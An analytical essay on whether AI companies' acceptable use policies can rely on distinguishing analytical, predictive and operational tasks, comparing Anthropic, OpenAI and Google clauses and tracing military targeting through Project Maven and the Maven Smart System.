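# Can acceptable use policies rest on classifying AI tasks as analysis or action?

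## What use policies are and what analysis, prediction and action mean in them

An acceptable use policy, or use policy, is the set of binding terms in which an AI company states what its products may and may not be used for. Many use policies restrict some kinds of work less than others. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the terms for the Claude models, a police force may use a model for legal research but may not have it suggest whom to arrest. Rules like this depend on a distinction between analysing information and acting on it. The distinction is harder to maintain when an analysis feeds a military strike, a prison sentence or a refused loan, because the analysis may have settled most of the matter before anyone acts. Anyone who drafts or judges a use policy has to decide how far the distinction can be relied on.

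### Where use policies come from

Libraries, schools, employers and website operators had use policies long before AI companies did. Some public libraries with 3D printers, for instance, forbid visitors from printing untraceable guns. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Klyman read them line by line and identified 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy at the time contained 69 of these, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, contained six.

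A company makes its use policy binding by including it in the terms of service or, where people can download the model, in the licence. The policy governs the person making a request. A model behaviour policy instead covers what the model does, such as which requests it refuses. A model card describes a model and its intended uses, but it is not a contract.

Klyman's counts show roughly what worried companies in early 2024. Of the 30 policies, 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment, but only seven had rules on weapons and seven on surveillance. Companies focused mostly on content, meaning what a model writes or draws. Klyman treated rules on end use (what a product is finally used for) separately.

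The content rules already contained a version of the distinction between analysis and action. As Klyman noted, they generally stop users from asking a model to produce toxic text, but a model will still rate the toxicity of text that someone else wrote. That seems right for hate speech, since rating a hateful post doesn't create another one. Identifying a vehicle in a war zone is less obviously harmless.

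Rules about decisions have since become common among the large companies. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek as of November 2025. All but DeepSeek had special requirements for high-stakes uses, typically including lending, hiring and medicine.

### Whom a policy binds, and what a company can do about a breach

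Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products. This includes people using its apps, developers building on its models, customers who access the models through a cloud provider or reseller, and end users of products sold by integrators, which are companies that build another company's model into their own products. Governments can sometimes negotiate different terms. The broadest is an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law allows.

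The terms may not hold in court against all these people. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that terms of service can at most bind the parties who deal with the AI company, and that they do not "run with" the output. If an analyst pastes a model's vehicle count into a briefing, a colonel in another unit who reads it has not agreed to the terms.

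Reselling models also complicates enforcement. Amazon's cloud business, one of Klyman's examples, offered models from seven developers and would have had to enforce several quite different policies at once. Klyman found little evidence that such distributors had built the tools to do this.

Use policies are weaker still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a reference to a use policy for only 106 of them. More than 60% came under permissive open-source licences, which grant broad rights that leave little legal room for a separate use restriction. Developers of open-weight models also have few practical ways to see what people do with their copies.

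A company that runs the model on its own servers can do more. Anthropic says it may warn a user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 42,000 bans overturned on appeal. The total includes bans for breaking the company's other terms, such as its rules on supported countries. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone beyond suspending accounts and sued for money or a court order. A ban prevents further requests but cannot recall an output that someone has already used.

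### Three kinds of task

In an analytical task, an AI system describes, summarises, translates or finds patterns in existing information. In a predictive task, it estimates something unknown or future, such as a risk score or a likely location. In an operational task, it selects, orders or carries out a step that changes something in the world.

Few policies use these three labels, though many rely on the distinctions between them. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2025, it said that its earlier exceptions for back-office tools and "analytical applications" in law enforcement had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses it permitted. The company changed the wording but not the substance, and continued to support "appropriate" analytical uses.

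Suppose a customer gives a model a satellite image of a depot outside a town, and the work then goes through four steps:

1. The model counts the vehicles and finds forty.
2. Using earlier images, it estimates where each of them will be tomorrow morning.
3. It ranks them by importance and puts three fuel trucks at the top.
4. An officer reads the list and orders an attack on the fuel trucks.

The first step is analytical, the second is predictive, and the fourth is clearly operational. The third is harder to classify because the computation is only sorting, which resembles analysis, but it ranks vehicles by their importance for some purpose. If the ranking measures what the enemy would miss most, the top of the list is a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack a specific person, object or place, made before anyone approves the attack. Errors in one step can also affect later ones.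 If the model labelled a water tanker as a fuel truck in the first step, the officer in the fourth may never see the image that would have shown the mistake.

The model could instead be given an image of a motorway. It counts the vehicles and estimates where they will be tomorrow morning, and a road authority uses the estimate to retime its traffic lights. Given an image of farmland at harvest, the model counts combine harvesters and grain lorries and estimates which fields they will reach next, and a grain buyer uses the estimate to book storage. The first two steps, counting and estimating, are the same as before. Even the motorway image could be the same as the earlier one, if the depot stands beside a busy road. If the road authority passes its forecast to an army, the army can use it without using the model. This is downstream repurposing, the use of an output, tool or dataset for a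 decision other than the one it was supplied for.

### Five things a rule can classify

A rule such as "analysis is allowed" sorts uses by task. Rules could sort uses by other criteria instead, and the two vehicle forecasts show how much the choice matters.

| What the rule classifies | Military strike | Traffic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Counting vehicles, estimating positions | Counting vehicles, estimating positions |
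| Output | A total and a map of likely positions | A total and a map of likely positions |
| User | An armed force or its contractor | A road authority |
| Purpose | Finding something to attack | Reducing congestion |
| Resulting decision | An order to attack | New timings for traffic lights |

In these first two steps, a rule about tasks or outputs would apply equally to the strike and the traffic forecast. The task first starts to look different at the ranking step, which a customer can do in a spreadsheet to avoid the rule.

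Each kind of rule exists in practice. The rule on rating toxic text sorts by task, and a ban on writing malware sorts by output. Alibaba's licence for its Qwen-VL model, which Klyman also examined, sorted by user, restricting firms with more than 100 million users of their own. OpenAI had a rule that sorted by purpose until January 2024, when it reportedly deleted a line against "military and warfare" uses. The high-stakes rules on loans and jobs sort by the resulting decision.

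Who uses an AI product does not determine its end use. An army may use it to draw up a hospital rota, and a civilian company may use it to choose military targets under contract. The end user, the one who finally uses the product, may also be someone the AI company has never heard of.

Many rules combine several of the five. For example, Anthropic's requirements for high-risk decisions about individuals exempt internal analysis that is not the final recommendation, so a rule about decisions contains an exception for a task. A reliance test can connect the two by treating an output as part of a decision when the decision-maker relies on it heavily enough. The classification then depends on how people use the output, which a supplier can rarely observe.

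### Decision support and the targeting sequence

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, identify three functions of such systems: describing, such as filtering and flagging intelligence; predicting, such as forecasting where enemy troops will move; and recommending, which includes nominating targets. One system may do any or all of these. The first two correspond to analysis and prediction. Recommending is harder to classify, because a recommendation changes nothing by itself, yet someone or something has made a selection.

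Blanchard and Bruun contrast decision-support systems with autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without human intervention. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant may attack at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The need for a person to act is probably the best reason to treat analysis more lightly than action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) emphasises that this person also carries the legal responsibility.

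It is unclear how much protection the person provides. According to Blanchard and Bruun, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong and could be checked, can reduce the human to a passive approver. Changing a setting can also change the type of system. For example, the American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages targets by itself.

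The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, from November 2021, divides the work into six steps for targets found too late to include in the day's planned attacks. Officers call this sequence the "kill chain".

- **Find:** sensors detect something that might be a target.
- **Fix:** staff confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for an attack.
- **Track:** sensors follow it, so that its position stays current.
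- **Target:** staff choose the effect they want and the means to achieve it, check the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, and obtain approval.
- **Engage:** someone confirms that the target is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator.
- **Assess:** staff find out whether the attack had the intended effect.

The doctrine gives some reasons for caution about drawing the line between analysis or prediction and action after "track". Staff already judge in the "fix" step whether an object is "worthy of engagement", which is more than description. The steps can also overlap or run in parallel. When an armed drone makes the first detection, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the attack may follow without a lengthy approval. The U.S. Air Force also describes targeting in general as "inherently estimative and anticipatory", so prediction is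 part of targeting itself. Still, approval is a definite event in the sequence, and a rule could apply at that point.

### What would count as the distinction holding up

First, a rule built on the distinction must catch the harmful uses. A rule that permits all analysis and prediction allows the first two steps of the strike, so it must stop the chain at the ranking or the order, even when a different tool or a person takes over at that point.

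A use policy must also allow harmless uses. A ban on predicting where vehicles will be would hinder the road authority as well as the army. This kind of overbreadth is a familiar problem in use policies. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery where they risked death or injury. Klyman thought this could plausibly cover a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot.

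Finally, someone who sees only part of the chain must be able to apply the rule. The AI company may see a request and an answer, the integrator its own product, and the officer a ranked list. Outsiders see less than any of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and what happens to models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A company may know much more than it publishes, but a regulator or journalist checking a policy has to work with what is public.

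This last requirement conflicts with the other two. A company can most easily observe the task and the output, but in the table the strike and the traffic forecast look alike on both. They differ clearly in purpose and decision, but the company often has only the customer's word for either. No rule will meet all three requirements perfectly, and a drafter may accept that some strikes will be allowed or that some traffic forecasts will need special permission. The mistakes of a rule that sorts tasks into analysis and action should be compared with the mistakes of rules that sort by user, purpose or decision.

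## How AI companies' current policies draw the line

Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, regulates recommendations about loans, jobs, medical treatment and similar matters, but mostly does not regulate the analysis behind them. It bans most uses in weapons, surveillance and policing, whether the model analyses, predicts or acts.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), posted in October, describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules. Claude had begun doing longer and more independent work, and the company had seen new kinds of misuse in weapons development, surveillance and influence operations. The company also wanted clearer requirements for fields such as health and finance, and new controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions by itself.

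Neither method depends on who the customer is. Anthropic doesn't categorically exclude any industry, so an arms manufacturer may use Claude for payroll but not for missile guidance software.

### Recommendations about people

Anthropic's requirements for recommendations apply in eleven "High-risk Areas": law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. When a customer uses Claude for a recommendation in one of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it before anyone passes it on as advice or uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence where the law requires one for the work. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI was involved.

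Anthropic uses "recommendation" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. In employment, it includes ranking candidates and evaluating a worker's performance. In medicine, it includes interpreting someone's test results to reach a diagnosis. In credit, it includes producing a credit score that a lender uses to decide on a loan. Interpreting test results is analysis and a credit score is a prediction, but Anthropic regulates both as recommendations.

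The policy then exempts work that is related to a recommendation without being one. The main exemptions are:

- general information, such as how mortgages work
- internal drafting, research, summarising or analysis that is not the final recommendation
- "carrying out a decision a person has already made"
- using a fixed rule or formula that leaves Claude nothing to judge about the person
- business tasks that involve no advice or decision about anyone in particular

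Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a car loan, and the bank uses Claude for part of the work:

1. Claude summarises her bank statements for a loan officer.
2. Claude recommends refusing the loan.
3. The officer reads the recommendation and refuses.
4. Claude records the refusal, closes the application and sends her a letter.

Only the recommendation in step 2 triggers the requirements, so it needs a qualified reviewer even though it changes nothing by itself. Nobody has to check the letter in step 4, which ends her application. A recommendation can therefore face stricter rules than the act that implements it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if analysis were safer than action.

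This makes sense because by step 4 the officer has decided, and Claude has no judgment left to exercise about the applicant. Checking every letter would mostly repeat the officer's work. But Claude can still make mistakes in carrying out a decision. Once an official has decided to stop a family's benefits, for example, Claude can stop the payments without a second check. If it stops another family's payments by mistake, that family may miss their rent.

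The larger weakness is in step 1. Claude's summary could leave out a note in the applicant's file explaining that she missed three payments while she was in hospital. If the officer reads the summary and decides to refuse without asking Claude for a recommendation, the summary counts as internal analysis. The policy then doesn't require the bank to have a qualified person check it, or to tell her that AI was involved. Even if Claude makes a recommendation, the officer may review it against the same faulty summary. Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful but does not specify whether the reviewer must go back to the bank statements.

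A customer could also try to stay exempt by asking Claude for the "main concerns" about an applicant rather than for a yes or no. Anthropic has partly anticipated this, since its policy also counts a "creditworthiness assessment" used for a lending decision as a recommendation. It is less clear whether such an assessment still counts when it appears in an internal memo, though Anthropic could settle this by adding one sentence. On a strict reading it does, because the policy lists it as a recommendation, but on a looser reading it is exempt because someone else writes the final recommendation.

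The exemption for business operations leaves a different gap. If the bank asks Claude which neighbourhoods have the most defaults, the answer isn't about any specific individual, so the requirements for recommendations don't apply. An officer could then use that answer to turn down applicants from those neighbourhoods.

Anthropic also bases some requirements for human review on the outcome of a decision. A customer may skip human review before paying an insurance claim, approving care that a clinician has ordered, or granting a public benefit if the decision is "wholly favorable" to the person and the law allows it. A partial payment does not qualify. An insurer can therefore let Claude assess every claim, pay the ones it accepts in full, and send the rest to a human. The need for review depends on whom a mistake would hurt, even though Claude performs the same task for every claim.

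### Commands to machines

When Claude controls hardware, the policy is closer to the usual idea that acting needs stricter rules than advising. Anthropic lists six kinds of "High-risk Physical Actions", such as driving through places where people may be present, using enough force to injure someone, and adjusting a drug dose. If the hardware takes these actions based on Claude's output without human approval, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude. Limits such as those on speed and force must also work independently of the model.

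Suppose an engineering firm uses a drone to inspect a bridge, and Claude plots the route. Anthropic's special requirements all apply if the route goes straight to the drone, but none apply if a qualified engineer checks it before takeoff. Software that only monitors the drone is also exempt.

This exemption is broader than the one for recommendations. A bank must still tell a loan applicant about the AI even after a qualified person reviews its recommendation. But once a qualified person reviews the drone's route, none of the requirements apply, not even the independent limits on speed. The engineer's review therefore matters a great deal, but routes can be hard to check. An engineer may see that a route avoids the bridge's cables without noticing that the planned speed is too high for the wind.

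### Weapons, surveillance and policing

Anthropic bans developing or operating software for the operation of weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Fire-control software works out how to aim and when to shoot. Human review does not create an exception, so a customer may not use Claude to write this software even if a qualified officer approves each shot.

The scope of "targeting" is less certain. The clause concerns software for weapons and their functions, and a program that ranks fuel trucks for a planning staff may not be connected to any weapon. Another clause lists "battlefield management" as an example of tracking a person or their property without consent, which it bans, but an army's fuel trucks are not obviously a person's property. A third clause bans facilitating any act of violence against people or property. Read literally, this would cover the ranking,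 and perhaps even the earlier vehicle count. So the policy probably does forbid most help with a strike, although it could forbid target nomination much more plainly.

Anthropic rejects the distinction between analysis and action more openly in its surveillance rules. It bans tracking a person without consent, whether in real time or "through analysis of previously collected data". If a detective gives Claude six months of a suspect's phone records and asks where he usually sleeps, Claude would only be finding a pattern in existing information, but Anthropic still bans it. The company also bans using Claude to improve someone else's surveillance tools, so the detective's software supplier cannot have Claude write the analysis program either.

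Aggregated or anonymised analysis remains allowed unless someone uses it for a purpose the section prohibits. This lets a road authority forecast traffic without asking every driver. Following each car by its number plate would come much closer to tracking people's property. An army's vehicle count may be just as aggregated as the traffic forecast, but the army loses the exemption if it uses the count for battlefield management. Anthropic therefore uses purpose to separate two tasks that may look alike.

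Anthropic's policing rule bars anyone from using Claude to "make or suggest" decisions to investigate, charge, arrest, detain, prosecute, sentence or release someone. Anthropic says such a suggestion does not count as a high-risk recommendation, so a police force cannot make it acceptable by having an experienced detective review it. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research and analysis. A prosecutor can ask what the courts have said about a certain kind of search, but asking whether the evidence in a particular file is enough to charge someone would probably be asking for a suggestion.

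Anthropic's policy treats immigration differently from policing. It lists asylum decisions among its high-risk recommendations, so an agency may have Claude recommend refusing asylum if a qualified official reviews the recommendation and the agency tells the applicant about the AI. The same policy forbids Claude from suggesting that police investigate a suspected shoplifter. The severity of the harm cannot explain this difference, since an asylum refusal can send someone back to a country where they may be killed. Anthropic may have wanted to keep Claude away from the police in particular, but the policy contains no explanation.

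### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's rules for police once depended much more on naming analytical tasks. Its June 2024 policy banned every official law enforcement application, with two exceptions. One was for back-office work, including training, call centre support, accounting and "document summarization". The other was for analysing data to find missing people, including victims of human trafficking, as long as this did not harm anyone's liberty or rights.

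These exceptions were hard to apply because the same task, such as summarizing documents, can be office work in one case and part of an investigation in another. Summarizing a new overtime policy is clearly back-office work, but a detective may use a summary of witness statements to decide whom to arrest.

Anthropic gave this confusion as its reason for rewriting its policy in August 2025. Under the current wording, a police force has to ask whether a summary suggests a decision. That is still difficult to judge, because a summary that lists three people who were near the shop may or may not suggest investigating them. But the question is at least about how the summary affects those people, rather than what kind of document it is.

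The rule also now covers decision support more clearly. The 2024 ban on "determinations" about parole and sentencing could be read to allow software that only advised a parole board, at least if the board did not count as law enforcement. The current rule includes the words "or suggest", which exclude that reading.

Removing the missing-person exception was less satisfactory, because it shortened the policy without making such cases clearer. Anthropic meant the 2025 rewrite to leave permitted uses as they were, but the current policy does not mention missing people. A missing girl cannot consent to an analysis of her phone records, and using them to find her looks like tracking her through old data. Police who read only the current policy might conclude that they may not use Claude to look for her.

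Anthropic's rules for recommendations have also changed. In 2024 it classified uses mostly by field, with broad entries such as products "affecting healthcare decisions". In August 2025 it said the requirements applied to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy has no such limit, so an employer who ranks job applicants for internal use must follow the requirements. This change is sensible, since applicants can miss out on a job because of a ranking they never see.

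Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the new policy with the September 2025 version and found other changes in what the company classifies. The new policy drops the ban on targeting voters based on individual profiles and concentrates on deception, such as fake accounts and hidden sponsors. A campaign may now analyse individual voters in ways the old policy prohibited, as long as it follows the remaining rules on privacy and honesty.

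As Rijo notes, Anthropic can also now act when it suspects a violation, whereas it used to act when it "learned" of one. This suits rules about purpose, because the company will rarely know for certain why someone wanted a list of vehicles. But a customer with a harmless purpose may lose access because the request looked military.

Anthropic's weapons rules also expanded. In 2024 the company banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, but didn't mention the software that operates them. The 2026 policy explicitly covers weapons guidance and control software, as well as arming drones and other vehicles. Anthropic had found several attempts to develop such software with Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Verge.

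### OpenAI: review for actions, approval for national security

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, ban automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", a rule based on actions rather than recommendations. The sensitive areas include credit, employment, housing, medicine, migration, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The previous version, from October 2025, covered high-stakes "decisions", according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a page that tracks the company's terms. The broader wording suits AI agents, which can submit a form or move money without anyone calling it a decision.

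Suppose the bank in the earlier example used an OpenAI model instead. Under this clause, the summary and the recommendation would not need separate reviews, but a human would have to review the matter before the refusal took effect. The officer's decision would probably count as that review. If the officer approved two hundred refusals at once and the model sent one of them to the wrong customer, nobody would have reviewed the step that harmed that customer. Anthropic's policy would not have required anyone to check the letters. However, OpenAI's clause does not require the reviewer to be qualified or the bank to tell applicants about the AI.

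OpenAI regulates some advice directly. Nobody may offer a tool that gives other people tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The company also bans estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling", even if a human reviews the estimate. The word "solely" may leave a loophole, because a police force that adds a single past conviction to a profile can argue that the score no longer rests on the profile alone.

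OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. This rule classifies uses by purpose, so it covers even modest analytical work. In a post about national security, OpenAI (2024) listed translation, summarising and logistics as possible government uses of its models. An intelligence agency now needs approval to translate letters, as it would for help with an attack, though approval for translation is presumably easier to get.

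The approval rule is OpenAI's latest step away from a simple ban. *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT* (Biddle, 2024) reported that until 10 January 2024 OpenAI prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then removed the reference to the military and warfare but kept a general ban on harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example. In its changelog, OpenAI describes the revision only as an attempt to be clearer and to give more guidance for particular services.

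To explain the change, a spokesperson told Army Technology that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this. This is a fair objection to banning a whole field, because such a ban treats protecting a hospital's software like planning an air raid if the same ministry pays for both. But the replacement was vague. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, another spokesperson would not comment on whether the ban on harming others generally excluded military use. An analyst who had ChatGPT summarise drone reports would not be harming anyone directly, even if the summary later helped someone choose a target.

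In July 2026 OpenAI published principles that address such cases. According to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company was expanding its work with the United States and allied governments and wanted to be open about how they could use its technology. Its usage policy now incorporates these principles.

In the principles, OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny", rather than a ban on targeting as a category, for systems that automate substantial parts of targeting or perform critical targeting functions bearing directly on the use of force. Reviewers are to consider what part a system plays in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether humans can manage it effectively. This replaces a line between analysis and action with a scale. A tool that counts vehicles would usually be near the low end, while one that nominates targets would be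 further up, even if an officer approves every attack.

Judging uses on a scale avoids some of the odd results of drawing a line, but it is harder for outsiders to apply. OpenAI compares its process to common law, in which earlier cases guide later ones. It commits to sharing those precedents internally, within legal and security limits, but not to publishing them, so a journalist could read the principles and still not know whether OpenAI would approve a program that ranks fuel trucks.

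OpenAI's principles also permit more help for police than Anthropic's public policy does. OpenAI will not support an automated determination that someone meets the legal standard for arrest, but its principles generally allow AI to inform human decisions. They therefore leave room for a system that suggests an arrest to an officer who makes a real decision about it, whereas Anthropic bans such suggestions.

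### Google, xAI and Meta

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* classifies the decision that results from using AI. It bans automated decisions made without human supervision that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk fields such as employment, healthcare and housing. The ban appears in a list of prohibited content, which is odd because a decision to evict someone is not content. The placement may be left over from when use policies dealt mainly with what a model writes.

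The word "detrimental" excludes automatic approvals from the rule, much as Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions does. "Supervision" may also require less than "review", since a manager who watches a dashboard of a thousand automated refusals is arguably supervising them without having reviewed any of them.

An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* prohibited automated decisions affecting people's rights or well-being. The current version prohibits them only when there is no human supervision. Google said in a post about a rewrite of the policy, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it was simplifying the language and categories and introducing no new policies. Anthropic said much the same in August 2025. Customers have reason to compare the old and new wording themselves, because they may see a new permission in what a company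 considers a clarification.

Google separately bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Unlike Anthropic, it does not specify in that clause whether studying old records counts as tracking. The detective with six months of phone records would have a stronger argument under Google's wording that the analysis is allowed, though that argument might still fail.

xAI was among the companies that Davidson and colleagues found to have special requirements for high-stakes uses. Meta took a cruder approach to machines in its policy for Llama 2. Its ban on dangerous uses of heavy machinery could cover a command that an engineer checks as well as one that goes straight to a robot. Klyman's robotics company would be better off under Anthropic's current policy, which allows both and requires extra controls only for the unchecked command.

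### The clauses compared

| Company | Clause | Thing classified | Treatment of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Recommendations in eleven high-risk areas | Output and the decision it serves | Exempt if internal and not the final recommendation |
| Anthropic | High-risk physical actions | Whether hardware acts without human approval | Monitoring and reviewed commands exempt |
| Anthropic | Weapons | Purpose of the software | Banned if it is part of a weapon's targeting or fire control |
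| Anthropic | Tracking people | Task, consent and purpose | Banned even on old data; aggregated analysis allowed unless the purpose is prohibited |
| Anthropic | Law enforcement and criminal justice | Resulting decision | Suggestions banned; legal research allowed |
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions | Action and its effect on a person | No separate review required |
| OpenAI | Predicting crime from traits or profiling alone | Output and the data behind it | Banned |
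| OpenAI | National security, intelligence and law enforcement | Purpose | Needs approval, like any other task |
| OpenAI | Targeting, under its national security principles | Role in targeting and closeness to force | More scrutiny as the role grows |
| Google | Automated decisions that harm people's rights | Resulting decision | Not restricted by this clause |
| Google | Tracking or monitoring people | Task and consent | No stated exemption in this clause |

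The companies' policies can treat the same request differently. Suppose a police force wants a model to rank twelve burglary suspects by how likely each is to be guilty, and a detective will check the ranking before acting on it. Anthropic's policy bans this as a suggestion about whom to investigate, even with the detective's check. OpenAI's policy requires the force to get approval and forbids basing the ranking only on the suspects' traits or profiles. Google's clause on automated decisions would probably allow the ranking because a human supervises the result, but its clause on monitoring might not.

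The force may not know which of these rules applies if it buys the ranking from an integrator whose product can run on any of the three companies' models. If the integrator switches models, the detective will see the same list of suspects, but the ranking may have gone from permitted to banned.

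## Sorting military tasks: from spotting an object to ordering a strike

An army can now use one program for every step from a satellite image to an order to attack. The American military's Maven Smart System is the best-documented example. It grew out of a project that only analysed images, so its history shows how an analytical tool can change after a company agrees to supply it.

### Project Maven and Google

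The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The project used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to pick out things an analyst should look at.

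In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was supplying some of the technology. Google said that its software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw. Managers had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the signatories replied that once Google delivered it, the military could easily use it to help with both. Several employees resigned and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

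Flagging a vehicle for an analyst counts as analysis on almost any definition. Google and its employees disagreed mainly about whether the company should also consider what the military would do with that information. The employees had good reason to ask, because the project searched drone footage for militant hideouts that the military might attack, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

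The employees' prediction came true. Palantir, an American data company, took over as the main contractor, and Project Maven's detections now appear in software that can also order a strike. A rule based on classifying tasks would have allowed the image analysis in 2018 and would still allow it today, because recognising a truck is the same task. After the protests, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its website in February 2025. In 2026 it accepted a clause allowing any lawful use of its Gemini models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

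### How Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System, usually called Maven, brings military data together on one map. In 2024 U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 data sources. CSIS takes this figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and adds that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and documents. Analysts used to gather these from separate terminals, sometimes on paper. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said his colleagues had spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

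Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person can then confirm or correct the label, which matters because the models make many mistakes. Air Force Times reported Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven's accuracy was roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then.

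Language models let users ask questions about all this material in ordinary English. They can summarise documents and look for patterns in thousands of detections over time. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An analyst could therefore ask for a summary, a forecast and a plan of attack in the same chat window.

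After a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That was slow, but it gave staff several chances to notice a mistake. It also made a use policy easier to write, because a company that supplied only the image software could at least say where its product's role ended.

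Several figures show how much faster targeting has become, though they measure different things:

- **About 20 people instead of more than 2,000.** In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the unit that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS quotes this comparison from an assessment of the exercises. Computers and communications had improved in other ways over those twenty years, so AI probably doesn't deserve all the credit.
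- **More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.** This is the number that the United States struck with Maven's help on the first day of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before.
- **More than 13,000 targets in 38 days.** Klare reports this figure from a White House count of 8 April. It comes to about 340 a day. The White House said that all of them were legitimate military targets, but journalists found destroyed civilian buildings.

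Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and that one person can now do it in four hours, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. That is about 14 seconds per strike. Other people also examine the targets, but the planner has little time to question what the software shows.

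### Placing each step in a tier

The table compares the Air Force's targeting sequence with what Maven does, and splits the "target" step into its separate tasks.

| Step | What happens in Maven | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Computer vision marks a possible target | Analytical |
| Fix | Staff combine sources to confirm what and where it is | Analytical, plus a judgment that it is worth attacking |
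| Track | Sensors follow it, and staff may estimate where it will go next | Analytical or predictive |
| Target: nominate and rank | The system lists possible targets by importance | Unclear |
| Target: estimate harm | Software estimates the collateral damage | Predictive |
| Target: choose a weapon | The system ranks aircraft and munitions | Operational, or advice on an operation |
| Engage | A user orders the strike | Operational |
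| Assess | Staff and software examine the damage | Analytical, until the system proposes new targets |

Most of the steps fit a tier reasonably well, but the tiers are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, includes collateral damage estimates among the tasks that AI-enabled tools perform or support. These estimates are predictions, so a rule that restricts predictions only lightly would treat them the same way as forecasts of fuel deliveries. Yet if an estimate puts the likely civilian deaths at three when the true number is thirty, a commander may approve an attack that he would otherwise have refused.

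By the time a model helps choose a weapon, an officer has already selected the target, and comparing aircraft by fuel and distance resembles ordinary logistics. Anthropic's exemption for carrying out a person's decision would be absurd here, because it would allow a model to do everything needed to kill someone as long as a person had chosen the target. A military rule that begins at target nomination therefore has to cover the later steps too.

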